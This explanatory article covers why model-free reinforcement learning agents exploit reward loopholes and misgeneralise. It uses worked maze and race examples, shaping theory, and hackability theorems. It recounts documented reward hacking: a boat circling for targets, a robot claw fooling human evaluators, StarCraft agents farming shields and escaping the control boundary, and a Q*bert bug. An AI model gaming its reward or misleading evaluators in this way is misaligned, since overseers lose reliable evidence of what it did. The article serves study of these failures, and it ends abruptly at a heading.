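# Why model-free reinforcement learning agents exploit loopholes and fail when their environment changes slightly

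## What is a model-free agent, and what are its two failures?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer supplies an environment for the agent to act in and a rule that assigns a numerical reward to what happens there. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play video games or control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

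Many of the best-known agents are model-free, which means they learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what those actions do to the environment. Some of them play games better than people do, but model-free agents also fail in two characteristic ways. Some collect a lot of reward by doing something the designer never wanted, and some lose much of their ability when the environment changes in a way a human player would hardly notice. One natural explanation for both failures is that the agent has no model of its world. A maze of nine squares is enough to show exactly what a model-free agent learns, which helps in judging that explanation.

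### A maze as a Markov decision process

The maze has three columns, A to C, and three rows, 1 to 3. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, A1. The goal is the top right corner, C3, and a wall fills the centre, B2. Two four-step routes lead to the goal, one up the left side and along the top, the other along the bottom and up the right side.

Researchers describe this sort of problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here the eight open squares) and a set of actions (up, down, left and right). A transition function, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this maze p(A2 | A1, up) = 1, but on a slippery floor it might be 0.8 because the move sometimes fails. A move into a wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was. A reward function gives a reward of 1 for the step onto the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every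 other step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The last ingredient is a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. The return of an episode is

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal in four steps earns a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and one that takes six steps earns 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the discount favours short routes. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the discount also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. At γ = 0 the agent would consider only the next reward.

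A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return. If the transition and reward functions of a small maze were known, a computer could work out the best policy without making a move. Reinforcement learning is for cases where those functions are unknown.

### Learning values

An agent can learn a policy by estimating how good each action is. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning stores these values in a table. The agent can move from seven squares in the maze and has four actions in each, so the table has 28 entries, all zero at the start.

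After every move the agent has the square it left, the action it took, the reward it received and the square s′ where it landed. It uses them to correct one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new square. The first two terms in the brackets form a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current table. The learning rate η sets how far the old entry moves towards that target.

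Suppose the agent is partway through training, with η = 0.5. It moves up from C1 to C2 and receives no reward. The table entry for "up" in C1 is 0.2, and the largest entry for C2 is 0.8. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which exceeds the old entry by 0.52. The new entry is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46.

Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way. *Reinforcement Learning* traces the process in a short corridor with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first episode to end in reward gives the final action a value of 1. The next episode gives the action before it 0.9, and a third gives 0.81 to the action before that. For this to work the agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior, so designers commonly have it take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise. If it goes on trying every action in every state, and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, the table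 provably converges to the Q-values of the best possible policy. In the nine-square maze the largest Q-value in each square would then be:

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | goal |
| 2 | 0.81 | wall | 1 |
| 1 | 0.729 (start) | 0.81 | 0.9 |

A video game has too many possible screens to list in a table. DQN, the deep Q-network of 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the same kind of target as above. DQN became famous for outplaying people at a number of Atari games. Unlike a table, which has no useful entry for a state the agent never visited, the network outputs Q-values for any image, even one unlike anything in training. The proof of convergence for tables does not carry over to networks.

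### Learning action probabilities

The other main approach leaves out the table of values and adjusts the policy directly. A policy-gradient method lets the agent play an episode, then raises the probability of the actions that a high return followed. With θ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, usually the weights of a neural network, the simplest version makes this change for the action taken at each step t:

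θ ← θ + η γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move θ to make the action more probable. Suppose the agent in A1 at first picks each of the four actions with probability 0.25, goes right, and reaches the goal in four steps. If the policy has one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, a single update with η = 1 raises the probability of "right" from 0.25 to about 0.41.

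The transition function does not appear in the update. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The transition terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient with respect to θ is zero. The environment therefore affects learning only through the states and rewards that the agent encounters.

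In the maze, an episode that wanders before it finds the goal still has a positive return, so the update makes the wasted moves more probable too. Only averaging over many episodes separates the good moves from the bad. Most practical versions of the method therefore take the actual return and subtract an estimate of the return expected from the state where the agent acted. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the action was than the policy's usual choice.

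PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used method of this type. It learns a policy and an estimate of the advantage, and limits how much each update can change the policy. IMPALA is another, built to gather experience from many copies of an environment in parallel. Researchers also use the name IMPALA for the image-processing network introduced with it, which some have used in other algorithms, including descendants of DQN. DQN, PPO and IMPALA are all model-free.

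### What the agent stores, and what it leaves out

After training, the Q-learning agent in the maze has 28 numbers. In A1, the entries for "up" and "right" are both 0.729. "Up" leads to A2 and "right" leads to B1, but you can't tell this from the two numbers, because A2 and B1 are equally far from the goal. If someone rebuilt the maze so that "up" from A1 led to B1 and "right" led to A2, all 28 entries would stay the same.

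Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) make this point about mazes in general in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. When the only reward is at the goal, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. A Q-value therefore shows whether an action brings the agent nearer, but not which square the action leads to when several are at the same distance. A policy-gradient agent may keep even less information, storing only probabilities such as 0.97 for "right" in A1.

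The Q-learning agent observed where each action led, since the square s′ enters every update, but it used the observation to correct a value and kept no record of it. DQN stores past transitions in a memory called a replay buffer so that it can train on them repeatedly. Once trained, however, the agent chooses its actions from the network's Q-values alone.

A model-based agent instead uses the same experience to estimate the transition and reward functions, then works out what to do from those estimates. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes the simplest way to get such an estimate, which is to count how often each action in each state led to each next state. In the nine-square maze, where nothing is random, trying every action once in every square is enough. The agent can then plan by setting each square's value to the highest available sum of the immediate reward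 and the discounted value of the next square, and repeating this for the whole grid until the values stop changing. Four passes over the grid produce all the values in the table above, without another move in the maze.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that in this branch of research a world model usually means a learned transition function and a reward predictor, though other fields use the term for many kinds of simulator. The essential part is the transition function, which represents how actions change the state.

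The difference between the two agents matters when the maze changes. Suppose someone blocks the passage between C1 and C2 after both agents have finished training, and each agent is standing in C1. The Q-learning agent still has 0.9 for "up" and 0.729 for "left", so it walks into the new wall. If it continues to learn with η = 0.5, each collision lowers the entry for "up" by 5 per cent, and "left" has the higher value only after five collisions. The entries for B1 and A1 are still out of date at that point, so the agent wastes more moves before it finds the way round by the left side. If training has stopped, as it has in most tests of generalisation, the agent pushes against the wall forever. The model-based agent also walks into the wall at first, because its model describes the old maze. But it can correct that one transition after one collision, recalculate, and take the six-step route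 round.

Model-free methods don't have to predict a complicated world, which is an advantage. In a video game, learning which button to press can be much easier than predicting the next image. But according to *Reinforcement Learning*, these methods may need a very large number of interactions to find a good policy.

### High reward, wrong result

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the first failure as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. It is also commonly called reward hacking. In one of their cases, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it.

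The maze can go wrong in the same way. A designer who fears the agent will rarely stumble on the goal might add a bonus of 0.2 for every step onto B1, a square on the way there. An agent that goes through B1 to the goal then earns 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929. An agent that steps back and forth between A1 and B1 forever collects the bonus on every second move, for a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 1.05, so the policy with the highest return never reaches the goal. With a bonus of 0.1, finishing would earn 0.83 and looping 0.53, and the designer would have noticed nothing wrong. The best-known real case of this pattern is a boat-racing agent that circled for bonus targets instead of finishing the course.

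The reward used in training is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what the designer wants. Specification gaming exploits a difference between the two, and it can happen without any change in the environment. It already occurs during training, where a designer who looks only at the return will mistake it for success. It does meet the algorithm's objective, since the convergence proof for Q-learning guarantees the highest return under whatever reward function the designer wrote.

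### Good in training, bad after a change

The second failure is poor generalisation. The agent does what the designer wants in training but does badly under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations it trained in and those it meets later. The shift may be large, such as a new layout, or as small as a new background colour.

Games with randomly generated levels are convenient for studying generalisation across environments. Each level is a separate Markov decision process with its own layout, drawn from a common family. Experimenters can train an agent on some levels, test it on others, and report the generalisation gap, which is the return on the training levels minus the return on the test levels. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes generalisation across environments from generalisation within a single one, where the agent must handle unfamiliar states of a level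 it has trained on. An agent may be capable of one kind of generalisation but not the other.

A low return after a change can mean two different things. One is loss of skill, where the agent no longer does anything well. Suppose an agent sees the maze as an image and has trained only with grey walls. When the designer paints the walls blue, the agent bumps into them and circles without getting anywhere.

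Suppose instead that the agent trained on many mazes of different shapes, always with the goal in the top right corner, and that the designer then moves the goal to the bottom right. The agent still takes the shortest path around the obstacles, but it goes to the empty top right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. In a well-known experiment, an agent trained to fetch a coin ran to the end of the level instead. "Goal" here means a place or object that the agent reliably reaches from different starting points, and it implies nothing about intentions. The return alone may not distinguish this failure from a loss of skill, so an experimenter has to look at where the agent goes.

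The lack of a model may explain the failure at the blocked passage, but it doesn't seem to explain why the agent exploits the bonus on B1. An agent with a perfect map of the maze would also calculate that 1.05 is more than 0.929, and would also walk in circles. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to errors in the task specification rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. Letcher and colleagues also show that a model-free agent trained on enough different goals can encode its environment's dynamics implicitly, so a model-free agent may still contain a model. Whether the lack of an explicit model causes either failure therefore needs testing, ideally by giving agents with and without one the same reward and the same change to the environment.

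## What loopholes have agents exploited?

Researchers have recorded dozens of cases of specification gaming, most of them in games and simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides its cases into two groups. In the first, the agent stays within the rules of its environment, but a flawed reward gives points for the wrong behaviour. In the second, the reward may describe the goal correctly, but a bug or missing restriction in the environment lets the agent collect the reward in a way the designers thought impossible.

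### Flaws in the reward

CoastRunners is a web game in which motorboats race around a course. Players score by hitting targets along the way and get no points for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained using the game's score as the reward. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and they had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

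The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

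In their post, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei suggest remedies but do not report retraining the agent with a better reward. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race, or people could rate the agent's episodes. They thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling.

Six months later, another OpenAI project showed that human feedback can have loopholes too. The team wanted to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object without writing the reward function by hand. Dharna and colleagues describe the procedure. The agent began by moving at random. From time to time, a person compared two video clips of its behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on it.

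The human evaluators saw the scene from only one angle, from which a claw in front of the object looked much like a claw around it. Their choices therefore rewarded both, and holding the claw in front takes far less skill than grasping. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object and never learned to pick anything up. It didn't need any notion of an evaluator to learn this, though people often describe the case as an agent tricking its evaluators. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

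In StarCraft II, a strategy game, the loophole came from a reward that the designers had added to help their agents learn. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turns small battles from the game into a test of cooperation. Each unit on one side is controlled by its own agent, which sees only the unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in AI commands the enemy. The designers care about the share of battles won, but their default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, so that the agents have something to learn from before they can win.

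Some enemies, the Protoss, have shields that an attacker must bring down before it can hurt the unit. The shields recharge if nobody attacks for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that trained teams had stopped killing Protoss units when they had the chance. Instead, they let the shields recover, shot them down again, and repeated the cycle.

A Stalker, a Protoss unit, has 80 points of shield, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bonuses of 10 for a kill and 200 for winning the battle. If similar values applied in Samvelyan's runs, and each point of damage earned one point of reward, then draining a single Stalker's shield three times earned more than the victory bonus. A team could therefore earn more by repeatedly draining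 shields until the time limit, which counts as a defeat, than by winning quickly.

The designers patched the exploit, though Dharna and colleagues do not describe how. Regeneration seems to have kept adding to the score. The benchmark scales its rewards so that a team should earn at most 20 in a battle, but the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate, according to *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter version of the benchmark.

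Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything significant, such as beating a gym leader. Rewarding only achievements would give the agent very little to learn from, so Whidden rewarded novelty instead. His program stored shrunken screen images. At each step it compared the current screen with the stored images, and if none was close enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

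At first this worked, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. But then it stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden saw that the spot had animated water, flowers and people walking about. Each combination of these moving parts made a slightly different picture, so the agent kept getting "new" screens by standing there, with much less effort than walking to the next town. He raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

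Researchers call this the noisy TV problem because an agent rewarded for novelty could watch television static forever. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required the animations and the agent's pixel-level view of the screen as well as the novelty reward. An agent that received only a list of the objects in view would soon have stopped earning novelty rewards from the flowers, though it might have found another endless source of novelty.

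### Flaws in the environment

Agents found another loophole in the StarCraft benchmark, in experiments without the extra rewards for damage. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents' rewards were rising, which the team took as a sign that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units running out of what Foerster calls the simulator's "field of control". Beyond that boundary, the game's built-in AI took over the units and fought fairly well, so the agents had raised their rewards by learning only to leave the area.

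The designers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. Samvelyan and colleagues offer an optional reward scheme that gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for damage. This is an obvious fix for the shield exploit, but it would not have prevented the boundary exploit, because the agents were collecting the reward for the right result without doing the work. *AI Finds A Way* describes the boundary exploit as appearing after the shield patch, but Foerster places it in the first experiments, so it isn't clear which exploit came first.

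One agent got a very high score by exploiting a bug in the Atari game Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. In each round, they made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to the weights of each, and let every copy play one game. They then moved the network's weights towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies. The method uses only the final score, without determining which actions earned it.

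One of the resulting players exploited the scoring without breaking any rule of the game. After collecting some points, it stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come close. Then it jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

Another agent found a bug in its game. After completing the first level, it jumped between platforms in what looked like a random pattern. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and the score rose quickly, reaching nearly a million points by the end of the episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw this when they watched the games, but they could not explain why it happened.

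The trick was unreliable. The researchers tested the same network in 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions, and it scored low in 22 of them. One training run in their results table averaged 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, a spread consistent with a few huge scores among many small ones. A reader who saw only that average would think the agent consistently played very well. The other two runs in that comparison averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

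They report no attempt to fix the bug, and they list the discovery among their paper's contributions. That is reasonable if the purpose is to compare search methods. Krakovna and colleagues similarly consider an exploit a good sign when a game serves only to test whether an algorithm can maximise an objective. An exploit becomes a problem when somebody wants the agent to complete the intended task.

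### Why the two groups overlap

Whether a loophole counts as a flaw in the reward or in the environment often depends on how the designers fixed it. Dharna and colleagues count the StarCraft boundary as an environment flaw because the designers changed the boundary, but they acknowledge that they would have counted it as a reward flaw if the designers had penalised the agents for crossing it. The shield exploit could also be classified either way, because designers could stop rewarding damage to a recharged shield or stop shields from recharging. In CoastRunners, the score rewarded the wrong thing, but the circling also required targets that reappear and a lagoon to turn in.

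A team at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena that at first had no edges. The hiders learned to pick up a section of wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers used both repairs, enclosing the arena and penalizing agents for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' fortifications, because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't on the ground.

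A case from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is even harder to classify. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, far more than any earlier method. The researchers found that the agent spent its time on the first level, where it looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which in NetHack make every monster on the screen change its appearance at each step. Often a monster next to the agent came to look like the Oracle, and the reward program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was beside the agent. One could blame the reward for relying on a symbol or the environment for supplying a false one.

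Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem by using "task specification" to cover both the reward and the training environment. They see a simulator bug as a symptom of the underlying fault, which is a wrong assumption by the designer. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had assumed, probably without considering the question, that the simulated physics would not allow this. On this view, the two groups have the same cause, and distinguishing them mainly helps a designer decide what to repair.

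### Which of these agents were model-free?

These cases are evidence about model-free reinforcement learning only if researchers trained the agents that way, and the accounts are often vague about this. OpenAI describes the CoastRunners player only as a reinforcement learning agent. *AI Finds A Way* doesn't name the algorithm behind the claw, the Pokémon player or either StarCraft exploit. Samvelyan and colleagues report StarCraft results for QMIX, a relative of Q-learning that trains a team of agents together, which is good evidence that the StarCraft agents were model-free. The other agents probably were too, because model-free methods were the usual choice for such work.

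The Q*bert player is a borderline example of a model-free reinforcement learning agent. The evolution strategy that trained it is literally model-free, because it learns no model of the game. But it doesn't use Q-values or policy gradients, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

Some other well-known examples do not involve reinforcement learning. CycleGAN is a pair of image-translation networks that researchers trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. A map has too little detail to reconstruct a photograph, so the networks hid the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed, and some became tall, rigid towers that moved fast by falling over. *AI Finds A Way* also mentions a 2021 NetHack contest in which many high-scoring entrants stayed on the early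 levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the goal of the game. Many of the strongest entrants were programs written by hand, so their programmers had found that loophole themselves.

Twelve of the cases that Dharna and colleagues describe are about reward hacking, and eight of those involve reinforcement learning agents. The other four involve the language model GPT-4, CycleGAN, an electronic circuit designed by artificial evolution, and a Doom player that an evolutionary algorithm trained inside a learned model of the game.

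Some exploits appear under more than one optimisation method. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and moved without putting its feet on the ground. Years later, a reinforcement learning agent with a humanoid body learned to glide on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the floor. Researchers have concluded that reward hacking is not specific to any one optimisation algorithm. These cases support that conclusion and suggest that the failure does not require model-free learning, but they don't show whether model-free agents are more prone to it.

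### What collections of cases can show

For a long time researchers shared stories of agents exploiting loopholes by word of mouth. In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues collected some of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which covers artificial life and evolutionary computation. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had listed around 60 examples of specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, appeared in August 2026 with 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Ten come from the public record and 16 are newly documented, mostly in the words of the people who did the experiments. Some of the 26 are successes rather than failures, such as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished professional players in 2016.

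One well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour can occur, but first-hand accounts are the best evidence because details change in retelling, even among specialists. Dharna and colleagues mistakenly call CoastRunners an Atari game. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting its targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides the agent towards the real goal, but according to OpenAI the points were the game's own score. This difference matters for lessons about reward design because, in OpenAI's account, the researchers trusted an existing score rather than designing a faulty bonus.

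A collection of this kind cannot show how common the behaviour is. *AI Finds A Way* gathered its stories through a public request for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and by approaching some researchers already known to have one. People don't submit accounts of agents that learned the task as intended, and exploits that nobody noticed are missing too, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the number of stories suggests. *AI Finds A Way* claims that mischief is the rule for AI agents and not the exception, which goes beyond what its evidence can support.

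Researchers would have to report every run, including those in which the agent found no loophole, to estimate how often agents exploit them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues come closest among the cases here. In their main comparison, they trained three Q*bert players with the evolution strategy. Judging by the scores, only one player found the bug, and it exploited it in eight of thirty games.

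## Why does maximising reward lead to loopholes?

A toy version of CoastRunners is small enough to work out by hand. The agent starts at a fork. If it drives ahead, it takes ten steps without reward and then crosses the finishing line, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If it turns off, it enters a lagoon and can't return to the course. There it takes two steps without reward and then hits a target, which gives a reward of 1. The target reappears after each hit, so the agent can hit it again every second step, forever.

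With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.0. Circling is worth

0.99² + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁶ + … = 0.99² / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.3

Circling is worth more to the agent than finishing, even though the prize for finishing is ten times the reward for a target. The agent can collect the prize only once, and it would have to be about 55 for finishing to be worth more. As with the bonus in the maze, an agent with a perfect model would also rank circling above finishing.

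### How the agent finds the loop

Suppose a Q-learning agent has already learned to finish. Its table has 9.04 for "ahead" at the fork and 0 for everything in the lagoon. It then turns into the lagoon at random and happens to hit the target. With a learning rate of 1, the entry for hitting the target becomes 1. On the next lap, the agent passes this value back to the step before, so the second hit raises the entry to 1 + 0.99² × 1 = 1.98. The third raises it to 2.94. Each update adds a new reward to the value of the laps already recorded, and the entry climbs towards a limit of about 50.3. After eleven hits, the value that reaches the fork is about 9.8, which is more than 9.04, so the agent now turns into the lagoon whenever it follows its table.

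A policy-gradient agent that usually finishes has an expected return of about 9. A long episode of circling earns far more, so the update makes circling more probable.

Neither agent can learn from a reward it has never received, so the loop can be reinforced only after the agent finds it by exploring. Suppose the agent has four actions and, at each step, picks one at random with probability 0.1. It takes any particular inferior action with probability 0.025. If reaching the target took three such actions in a row, the agent would reach it about once in 64,000 episodes. A training run of 10,000 episodes would have roughly a 15 per cent chance of finding it. With the same reward, most runs would produce a good racer and a few would produce a boat that circles. Chance may also explain why only one of the three Q*bert players seems to have found the scoring bug.

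Lacking a model can protect an agent from a loophole. A model-free agent has to find the loop by chance, whereas a planner whose model includes the lagoon can work out that circling earns reward without ever driving there.

### Bonuses that an agent cannot farm

Exploration is also why designers add intermediate rewards, such as the StarCraft points for damage. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa(λ), a model-free relative of Q-learning, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot football, where the rewards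 for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the standard remedy, reduces the bicycle problem to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and future rewards are not discounted. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this without limit.

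The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus when it moves to a higher potential and a penalty when it moves to a lower one. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row still give a bonus of 3 for each step forward, but each step back now carries an extra penalty of 3. The bonus and penalty cancel, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

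The same form fixes the maze with nine squares, where a bonus of 0.2 for every step onto B1 made stepping back and forth worth more than reaching the goal. Suppose B1 instead has a potential of 0.2 and every other square has 0. Stepping onto B1 then adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Stepping off subtracts 0.2 one step later, which the discount also reduces to 0.18. Stepping back and forth is now worth nothing, and going through B1 to the goal is worth 0.729, as it was without the bonus.

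The proof for the general case adds up the bonuses over an episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, assuming the final state of an episode has a potential of 0. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so the bonuses change the return by the same amount whatever the agent does and cannot change which policy is best. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later worked out the full set of reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

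These bonuses can help without changing the best policy because they work like a first guess at the Q-values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q-values start out equal to the potentials. The guess influences what the agent tries early on, and experience can correct it.

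In practice the benefit may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally. But they were much less sensitive to scale, which is useful because badly scaled bonuses often cause problems.

The theorem also holds when the original reward is flawed, so adding potentials does not correct the flaw. In the toy race, the target is part of the game's own score. A designer could add potentials along the course to help the agent find the finishing line, but circling would still be worth about 40 more than finishing.

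### When are two rewards safe to swap?

A designer who cannot write down the true reward might hope for a proxy that is at least harmless, so that any improvement in the proxy leaves the true return no worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

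J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. Ties don't count, so one reward may treat two policies as equal where the other separates them.

Suppose the designer of the toy race cares only about finishing, so the true reward is 10 for crossing the line and nothing for the target. The table gives the returns for four policies. One drives into a dead end and parks, and another tosses a coin at the start to choose between finishing and parking.

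| Policy | Proxy, finish pays 10 | Proxy, finish pays 60 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 9.0 | 54.3 | 9.0 |
| Circle | 49.3 | 49.3 | 0 |
| Park | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish or park, by coin toss | 4.5 | 27.1 | 4.5 |

With only the first two policies, the pair of rewards is hackable when the proxy gives 10 for finishing, because circling has the higher proxy return and finishing has the higher true return. Raising the prize to 60 gives finishing the higher return under both rewards, so the pair is no longer hackable. Adding parking doesn't change this, because parking and circling have the same true return. Adding the coin toss makes the pair hackable again, because circling beats it by 49.3 to 27.1 under the improved proxy but loses by 0 to 4.5 under the true reward.

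The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If a set contains a policy and all slight variations of its action probabilities, two reward functions are hackable on that set unless they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Such sets include the set of all policies, the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best return, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. A designer therefore can't avoid hackability by considering only good policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

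Maximising reward can lead to loopholes because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The weights are the rewards for those actions in those states, so two reward functions that rank policies differently have different weights. If the policy can vary in every direction, some small change in its behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. This holds for any transition function and learning algorithm, so it applies equally to an agent with a perfect model.

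The second theorem is more encouraging. For any reward function on a finite set of policies, there is another that is unhackable with respect to it, ranks the policies differently, and does not treat them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line, a condition missing from the original statement.

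The policies "finish" and "circle" show why. Any two points lie on a line, and a reward function can only rank "finish" higher, rank "circle" higher, or tie them. If neither of two reward functions ties them, the two must either agree completely or reverse each other, so a proxy that differs can't be harmless. Adding "park" takes the set off the line, because the three policies visit different parts of the race. The improved proxy then differs harmlessly from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the omission of sets that lie on a line as minor, since policies of practical interest rarely form one.

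The second theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and a designer can easily choose an unsuitable one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, which gives it eight possible policies. If the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, a reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, rewarding them equally is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal rewards become hackable, because they rank cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

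### What "hackable" does not imply

Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable when the agent can choose from all policies, but this doesn't mean that almost every trained agent will hack its reward. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. The difference between those two policies may be tiny, and training may never come near either of them. In the toy race, an agent that finds the best policy under the improved proxy will finish the race, even though that proxy is hackable.

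The definition of hackability also covers harmless disagreements between the true reward and the proxy. Some complicated behaviour might score very well on the true reward and poorly on the proxy, but an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and leave the question of whether hacking occurs to experiments.

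They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem implies that a learned reward is hackable if it is at all inaccurate, but not that optimising it is unsafe, because safety depends on which policies the training reaches. They also note that researchers had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

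### What happens as agents become more capable

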